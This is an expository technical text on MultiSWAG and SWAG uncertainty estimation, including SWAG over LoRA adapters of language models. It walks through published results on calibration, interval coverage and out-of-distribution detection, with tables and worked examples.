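MultiSWAG puts a separate Gaussian around each of several solutions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, proposed training $M$ networks independently, running SWAG on each, and averaging the predictions of networks drawn from all $M$ Gaussians. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) gives the resulting distribution as

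$$q(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal N(\theta_m,\Sigma_m),$$

where $\theta_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ are the SWAG mean and covariance of run $m$. If $v_m$ is the variance of the sampled predictions within run $m$ and $\bar f_m$ is their average, the total variance of a prediction is

$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\bar f_m-\bar f)^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary SWAG variance, averaged over runs. The second comes from differences between the runs' predictions, which single-run SWAG leaves out. A deep ensemble has only the second term because it uses one network per run.

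The equal weights are a simplification, since an exact Bayesian average would weight each region by its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov argue that this matters less than it seems, because the aim is to compute the predictive distribution accurately, and a second network that makes the same predictions as the first adds almost nothing to that. On this view, deep ensembles, which many researchers had regarded as an alternative to Bayesian methods, are a good approximation to Bayesian model averaging. This is a reason to use several runs, but it means no longer claiming that the samples represent the posterior faithfully.

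Wilson and Izmailov supported it with a small regression problem for which Hamiltonian Monte Carlo could compute a nearly exact answer. A deep ensemble came close to that answer, and got closer as they added networks. Variational inference around a single solution was far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data, and drawing more samples from it made almost no difference. They did not include SWAG in this comparison, but drawing more samples from one SWAG Gaussian would have the same limitation.

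Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity. They drew 20 networks from the Gaussian fitted to each training run. MultiSWAG had a clearly lower negative log-likelihood than deep ensembles on heavily corrupted images, and on mildly corrupted ones it did better when there were only a few training runs. It takes no more training time than a deep ensemble with the same number of runs, but prediction takes 20 times as many network evaluations. MultiSWA avoids the extra evaluations by using only the SWA network from each run, and it also beat deep ensembles. Some of MultiSWAG's advantage therefore comes from averaging weights rather than sampling them.

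The same is true of single-run SWAG. For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, Maddox and colleagues measured an NLL of 0.947 for one SGD network, 0.737 for SWA and 0.660 for SWAG, so the weight average alone accounts for 73% of SWAG's improvement over SGD. They also compared SWAG with ensembles on this network.

| Method | Training runs | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 1 | 0.660 |
| Ensemble of SGD networks | 3 | 0.692 |
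| Ensemble of SGD networks | 5 | 0.648 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 3 | 0.618 |

One SWAG run matched the NLL of an ensemble of between three and five ordinary SGD runs. Its accuracy was 79.9%, lower than the 82.1% of the three-network SGD ensemble. Averaging independent networks can correct a wrong label because the networks make different mistakes. Networks drawn from one SWAG Gaussian mostly share their mistakes, so averaging them mainly lowers the confidence of the predictions.

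In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) turned this kind of comparison into a score called the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of independently trained networks that would perform as well as a given method. Their broad study of image classification showed that many sophisticated methods were equivalent to an ensemble of only a few networks. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg similarly find that the methods with the strongest uncertainty estimates are consistently those that cover several separate solutions. They include MultiSWAG in this group, but not SWAG.

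### Where several runs widen regression intervals

Yadav and colleagues tested a MultiSWAG mixture of ten runs. The table compares it with single-run SWAG on the eight UCI datasets at 90% nominal coverage.

| Dataset | SWAG coverage | MultiSWAG coverage | SWAG W1 | MultiSWAG W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 96% | 98% | 0.060 | 0.093 |
| Energy | 70% | 80% | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| Naval | 79% | 84% | 0.064 | 0.023 |
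| Power Plant | 31% | 35% | 0.174 | 0.163 |
| Kin8nm | 61% | 69% | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Concrete | 47% | 56% | 0.128 | 0.106 |
| Protein | 43% | 47% | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| Wine | 26% | 34% | 0.189 | 0.174 |

MultiSWAG had higher coverage than SWAG on all eight datasets and a better W1 on all but Yacht, where SWAG's intervals were already too wide. On the other seven, the 95% confidence intervals for the two methods' W1 values do not overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. MultiSWAG also had lower prediction error and CRPS on all eight. Unlike averaging within one run, averaging across runs improved both the centre and the width of the predictive intervals.

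The gains are modest where coverage was lowest. On Wine, coverage rose from 26% to 34%. If the errors are roughly normal, that means the intervals became about a third wider, but they needed to be five times as wide. Disagreement between runs captures another part of weight uncertainty, but the intervals still leave out observation noise.

Averaging several runs also improved how the spread varied between inputs. After temperature scaling, MultiSWAG's intervals were 4% to 16% narrower than SWAG's on all eight datasets. This made them slightly narrower than split conformal intervals on Yacht and Energy, but they were still 3% to 32% wider on five others and almost three times as wide on Naval.

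MultiSWAG stood out most in the extrapolation test. Yadav and colleagues ran it on only 24 of the test's 183 conditions because each needed ten training runs. On those 24, it had the lowest average W1 of any method, 0.168, against 0.205 for Stochastic Attention. Most of the advantage came from Naval, where MultiSWAG's coverage was 91% and no other method came near the nominal 90%. Yadav and colleagues do not specify whether they measured the 91% before or after temperature scaling. With so few conditions, the result may also depend on which ones they chose.

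Using several runs plausibly helps beyond the training range because the runs start from different weights. In the earlier model $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, where $x_2$ was zero in every training example, each run leaves $\theta_2$ close to its random starting value, which differs between runs. If these starting values have a standard deviation of 0.5 and weight decay has not shrunk them much, the runs' predictions for $x_2=5$ have a standard deviation of about 2.5. This spread depends on how the programmer initialised the weights, so it need not match the uncertainty that a chosen prior would imply, but it still indicates that the data provide little information about such inputs.

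### Why ten runs barely helped on ClimaX

On ClimaX, using ten runs instead of one barely changed W1, which averaged 0.2244 for MultiSWAG and 0.2253 for SWAG, but it raised the preparation time from 28.6 hours to 11.9 days. After temperature scaling, both had a W1 of 0.068, and MultiSWAG's ranges were about 7% narrower than SWAG's.

Combining runs raised the spread term of the CRPS from 5.41 to 5.82, or by 7.6%. If the samples are roughly normal, their variance rose by about 16%, so the typical difference between runs was only about 0.4 times the spread within one run. On the UCI datasets, where coverage improved more, the runs must have differed more relative to the spread within each.

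The ten ClimaX runs may have been too similar because they all started from the same pretrained network and fine-tuning changed only the adapters and the normalisation layers. LoRA adapters normally start with one of their two matrices at zero, which would give all ten runs identical predictions at the start. The runs may then settle into the same region of low loss, leaving MultiSWAG with ten overlapping Gaussians around nearly the same solution.

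Fort and colleagues provide some indirect support. They varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. Both made the trained networks' predictions differ, but the starting weights had a larger effect. They also tested a sampling method that repeatedly raises the learning rate to move from one solution to another. The networks it produced varied less than independently trained ones, which they tentatively attribute to the shared starting point. But both experiments used image classifiers trained from scratch, not adapters on a pretrained model.

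Other evidence fits the hypothesis less well. The runs on TimesFM, the time-series model, also shared a pretrained network, yet MultiSWAG covered 22 of the 96 values in the plotted test window and SWAG only 13, though one window is again weak evidence. On Power Plant and Wine, networks trained from scratch improved W1 by only 0.011 and 0.015. The amount of data could instead explain the ClimaX result, because ClimaX has so many training examples for each adapter weight that even separately pretrained networks might agree closely on ordinary weather.

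Yadav and colleagues did not test these explanations against each other. One experiment that needs little computation would train the ten UCI networks from the same starting weights and change only the order of the data. If MultiSWAG's gains in coverage disappeared, the shared starting weights would be a more convincing explanation for the ClimaX results. A more direct test would fine-tune several separately pretrained versions of ClimaX, but this would take much more computation.

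ClimaX's intervals would still be too narrow if its runs varied more. If the differences between runs were five times as large, the total standard deviation would be about 27 m²/s², and the nominal 95% intervals would contain about 16% of outcomes, assuming normally distributed errors.

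## SWAG on the adapters of language models

For a language model with 7 billion weights, SWAG's two running means and 20 deviations would contain 154 billion numbers and take up about 600 gigabytes. Researchers have made SWAG practical for such models by fitting the Gaussian only to LoRA adapters.

### A Gaussian over the adapters

LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

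$$W=W_0+BA .$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's factors, not the curvature and batch size of earlier sections. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many.

SWAG treats the entries of all the $A$ and $B$ matrices as one long vector and otherwise works as before. Because the stored deviations cover all the adapters, the Gaussian can also represent correlations between layers. With 4.5 million adapter weights and $K=20$, SWAG stores 99 million numbers, about 0.4 gigabytes. To sample a model, the user draws one vector from the Gaussian, splits it into adapter matrices and attaches them to the frozen backbone, which all the samples share. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* does this with about 10 million adapter weights on a backbone of about a billion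 weights.

The resulting posterior takes the backbone as given. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, write the Bayesian average for adapters as an integral over $A$ and $B$ only, with $W_0$ fixed. If the backbone were uncertain too, the variance of a prediction $f$ would have two parts:

$$\text{Var}(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{W_0}\big[\text{Var}(f\mid W_0)\big]}_{\text{disagreement among adapters}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}_{W_0}\big(\mathbb E[f\mid W_0]\big)}_{\text{disagreement among backbones}} .$$

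SWAG on adapters estimates the first part for a single backbone and leaves out the second. Suppose the pretraining text mentioned a rare mineral only once, and incorrectly. Fine-tuning on unrelated quiz questions will hardly change what the model learned from that sentence, so all the sampled models will probably repeat the mistake with similar confidence. The omission may matter little for common knowledge, because the pretraining text contains so much data about it.

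### Why the product is not Gaussian

A Gaussian over $A$ and $B$ does not produce a Gaussian over $BA$, which is what actually changes the model. The simplest case has one number in each factor, so the update is $ab$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If both are one standard deviation above their means, the product is 2.25, which is 1.25 above its mean of 1. If both are one standard deviation below, it is 0.25, only 0.75 below. The product therefore has a longer tail on one side, which a Gaussian cannot have. Writing $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ for the deviations shows where this comes from:

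$$ab=1+\delta_a+\delta_b+\delta_a\delta_b .$$

An adapter's update is a product of factors. For two scalar factors with mean 1, the product equals 1 plus each factor's deviation from its mean, plus the product of the two deviations. Without that last term, a Gaussian over the factors would give a Gaussian update. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the term is small. The update is 1.21 when both factors are one standard deviation above their means and 0.81 when both are one below, compared with 1.2 and 0.8 without the term. A narrow Gaussian over the factors therefore gives a nearly Gaussian update.

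The factors can also change without changing the model, since doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves $ab$ the same. Snapshots at $(1,4)$, $(2,2)$ and $(4,1)$ all give an update of 4, but their average, $(2.33,\,2.33)$, gives 5.44. SWAG would centre its Gaussian on this average, which gives a different model from all three snapshots, and would count the spread between them as uncertainty even though their predictions are identical. Real snapshots probably lie much closer together, which makes the error smaller.

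*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* proves that a distribution over two thin factors puts all its probability on matrices of limited rank, which have zero volume among all matrices of the same size. Sampled adapters can therefore never produce most of the possible changes to $W$.

Fixing one factor makes the update Gaussian again. BLoB, one of the methods that Samplawski and colleagues compare, learns a Gaussian over $A$ alone.

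### The first tests on a large language model

Emre Onal and colleagues introduced the combination of SWAG and LoRA in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday knowledge. The adapters had rank 8 and modified the output layer and the query and value matrices of the attention layers.

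After trying many schedules, they collected snapshots at a constant learning rate, half the maximum used in fine-tuning. They drew 15 models from each Gaussian and repeated each experiment three times. They don't give $K$. They report a sample scale of 1.0, which doubles the standard covariance if their code applies the scale as TorchUncertainty does.

Each cell below gives the expected calibration error, then the NLL. Lower is better for both.

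| Method | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.091 / 0.68 | 0.064 / 0.69 | 0.083 / 0.68 | 0.303 / 1.14 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.087 / 0.68 | 0.066 / 0.69 | 0.075 / 0.68 | 0.078 / 1.20 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.090 / 0.68 | 0.045 / 0.65 | 0.066 / 0.67 | 0.053 / 1.08 |
| SWA | 0.149 / 1.00 | 0.142 / 0.89 | 0.142 / 1.06 | 0.279 / 1.87 |
| SWAG | 0.048 / 0.60 | 0.110 / 0.79 | 0.065 / 0.62 | 0.109 / 1.12 |
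| MultiSWAG, five runs | 0.047 / 0.49 | 0.047 / 0.59 | 0.064 / 0.53 | 0.049 / 0.91 |

(Plain LoRA's calibration error of 0.303 on ARC-Challenge has a standard error of 0.194, so it is too noisy to count as evidence for SWAG.)

SWAG was more accurate than plain LoRA on all four datasets, by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points. SWA was about as accurate as SWAG, so weight averaging explains this gain. SWAG also had a better NLL on three of the datasets, though the difference on ARC-Challenge was negligible. On CommonsenseQA, SWAG was worse on both calibration measures.

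SWA had a much higher NLL than plain LoRA on every dataset. Averaging the weights had usually reduced overconfidence in the image classifiers of 2019, but here it accompanied greater overconfidence, perhaps because the additional training overfitted the small datasets. Sampling then lowered the confidence again, as averaging probabilities generally does. Much of SWAG's apparent benefit over SWA therefore comes from reducing overconfidence that was less severe in plain LoRA.

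MultiSWAG had the best NLL of these methods throughout. It needs five training runs, but so does the ordinary ensemble, which barely improved on plain LoRA. Onal and colleagues found the ensemble's small gain surprising because ensembles had helped in earlier work.

The SWAG experiments on LLaMA-2-7B did not include temperature scaling, so the table cannot show whether SWAG's sampled weights do anything that rescaling the logits would not. Samplawski and colleagues found that temperature scaling was often competitive with Bayesian adapters on the usual multiple-choice sets. That result may not carry over to SWAG on LLaMA-2-7B, because their benchmark doesn't include SWAG and uses the newer Qwen3 models, which had less room for improvement on some of these questions. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge only from 91.2% to 91.8%, whereas LLaMA-2-7B was at 57.8% after plain fine-tuning.

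### Unfamiliar questions

Onal and colleagues tested SWAG on unfamiliar questions by fine-tuning on OpenBookQA and then asking questions from four other sets. SWAG remained more accurate than plain LoRA but was less well calibrated on all four, even though sampling had been useful for unfamiliar images. For questions on computer science, its calibration error was 0.207, against 0.114 for plain LoRA.

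They also tested whether unfamiliar questions received more uncertain predictions. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Using the entropy of the averaged prediction, SWAG, which draws its adapters from one Gaussian, did worse than a single model. It scored 0.72 to 0.84, compared with 0.78 to 0.92 for plain LoRA and 0.86 to 0.97 for the ensemble. The ensemble's adapters, which came from separate runs, gave a useful warning on most sets even though they hardly improved calibration on OpenBookQA.

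### Smaller adapters

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* reduces the number of uncertain weights much further. It places a small square matrix $R$ between two frozen factors:

$$W=W_0+ARB .$$

By default, $A$ and $B$ come from the singular value decomposition of $W_0$, which identifies the directions in which that matrix acts most strongly. Only $R$ changes during fine-tuning. At rank 8 it has 64 entries, whatever the size of $W_0$. Because the update is linear in $R$, a Gaussian over $R$ gives an exactly Gaussian update, with covariance

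$$\Sigma_{\Delta W}=(B^{\top}\!\otimes A)\,\Sigma_R\,(B^{\top}\!\otimes A)^{\top},$$

where $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which here turns the two-sided multiplication by $A$ and $B$ into a single matrix. The restriction is severe, since the sampled models can differ only in how they combine directions chosen before fine-tuning began.

The researchers tested it on RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with $K=10$ and 15 draws. They report medians over several random seeds but don't state the number of seeds. In CoLA, the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in SST-2, whether a film review is positive.

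| Method, all at rank 8 | Numbers stored | CoLA: calibration error / NLL | SST-2: calibration error / NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.8 million | 0.125 / 0.933 | 0.032 / 0.198 |
| SWAG on LoRA | 9.4 million | 0.037 / 0.351 | 0.030 / 0.141 |
| Plain training of $R$ | 6,000 | 0.059 / 0.440 | 0.034 / 0.175 |
| SWAG on $R$ | 74,000 | 0.044 / 0.372 | 0.019 / 0.152 |

SWAG on $R$ came close to SWAG on full adapters with less than a hundredth of the storage. It lost 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on CoLA and 1.4 on SST-2, but a rank of 25 recovered most of that loss. On CoLA, plain training of $R$ already produced much less overconfidence than plain LoRA, so having fewer trainable weights accounts for much of the improvement there.

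The researchers also varied $K$. On CoLA, SWAG-Diagonal, which omits the low-rank matrix, achieved only about 27% of the full method's NLL improvement on LoRA adapters, but about 80% on $R$ at rank 16. They suggest that the projection separates the weights' effects, which makes correlations less important. On MRPC, a paraphrase test, SWAG-Diagonal helped little or not at all with either kind of adapter. Its good results on images therefore don't reliably predict its performance on adapters.

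On LLaMA-2-7B, SWAG on $R$ (rank 64, $K=5$) left the model considerably overconfident. It reduced the calibration error on ARC-Challenge from 0.299 to 0.205, while a Laplace approximation over matrices of the same size reduced it from 0.233 to 0.079. The researchers conclude that the choice of Bayesian method matters for large models. However, they tuned the Laplace approximation's prior after training, which affects the approximation's width, and collected SWAG's snapshots at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. In theory, SGD at such a low rate produces a narrow Gaussian, so a larger rate or covariance might have narrowed the gap.

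SWAG's lower confidence also failed to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text. For LoRA adapters trained on CoLA, SWAG raised the average entropy of predictions on MRPC sentences from 0.02 to 0.36. But its AUROC for distinguishing MRPC sentences from CoLA sentences was 0.44, which is worse than chance, compared with 0.67 for plain LoRA. SWAG on $R$ reached 0.73, compared with 0.70 for plain training of $R$.

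### SST-2 without a pretrained model

SWAG did less well on SST-2 in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, which trained a small transformer with 9.9 million weights from scratch, without adapters. The researchers trained it for 20 epochs with AdamW, then ran 20 epochs of SGD to collect snapshots, with $K=20$. They drew 200 networks and used four seeds.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 81.2% | 0.490 |
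| SWAG | 80.8% | 0.556 |
| Paper's own low-rank posterior | 80.6% | 0.527 |
| Deep ensemble of five | 82.5% | 0.434 |

SWAG's NLL was worse than a single ordinary network's, whereas on RoBERTa-large it had been better. The difference may be due to pretraining or to the additional 20 epochs, which gave the network more time to overfit. The comparison doesn't include SWA alone, which would help separate the effect of the extra training from that of sampling.

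### Human disagreement

People sometimes disagree about what a sentence means, and a good language model might be expected to be less certain in those cases. Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023) tested whether SWAG helps with this in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*. They fine-tuned all the weights of RoBERTa-base to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each pair of sentences in the test data. The researchers used 20 draws from SWAG and measured the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the shares of the five votes.

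| Test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SWA | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| MNLI, same genres as training | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| MNLI, other genres | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Trained on SNLI, tested on MNLI (same genres) | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

SWAG's predictions were closest to the votes every time. Over five runs, its accuracy on SNLI was 91.6%, almost the same as SWA's 91.5%, so its improvement over SWA came mainly from better probabilities rather than more accurate labels.

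But a model can improve on this measure without recognising which sentence pairs people disagree about. Suppose all five people agree on one pair and split three to two on another. A model that gives the majority label a probability of 0.98 and each other label 0.01 on both pairs has an average cross-entropy of 0.94. Lowering the 0.98 to 0.80 improves the score to 0.64, although the model is still equally confident about both pairs. Talman and colleagues report that SWAG's uncertainty follows human confusion closely on individual examples, but they call this analysis preliminary. Comparing SWAG with a temperature-scaled model, or correlating SWAG's uncertainty with the votes pair by pair, would be a better test.

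SWAG's spread also differs in principle from disagreement among readers. The spread is meant to represent uncertainty about the weights, which shrinks with more data, while the disagreement is observation noise. So if SWAG matches the readers' votes on a dataset of one size, it may not match them on a larger one.

### Confidence and spread

A classifier's confidence can be right even when the spread across its weights is wrong. In the earlier two-label example, the sampled networks' probabilities averaged about 0.87. A single network with a logit of 1.9 gives the same probability with no spread. Calibration error and NLL are the same in both cases, so neither can show whether SWAG's Gaussian is too narrow. Remaining overconfidence, as on ARC-Challenge, is only weak evidence of too little spread, because the mean logits may be too extreme. Good calibration on multiple-choice questions is therefore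 compatible with the very low interval coverage that Yadav and colleagues found for adapter-based SWAG on weather and time series.

A more direct check compares the sampled adapters with adapters from separate training runs. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* does this for the log-odds that vision-language models give to an answer. The means agreed strongly, but the agreement between variances depended on the scale of SWAG's covariance. The paper's usual scale of 2.0 is four times the standard covariance. This comparison measures the spread itself, unlike accuracy, calibration error and NLL, although separate training runs are not exact posterior samples either.
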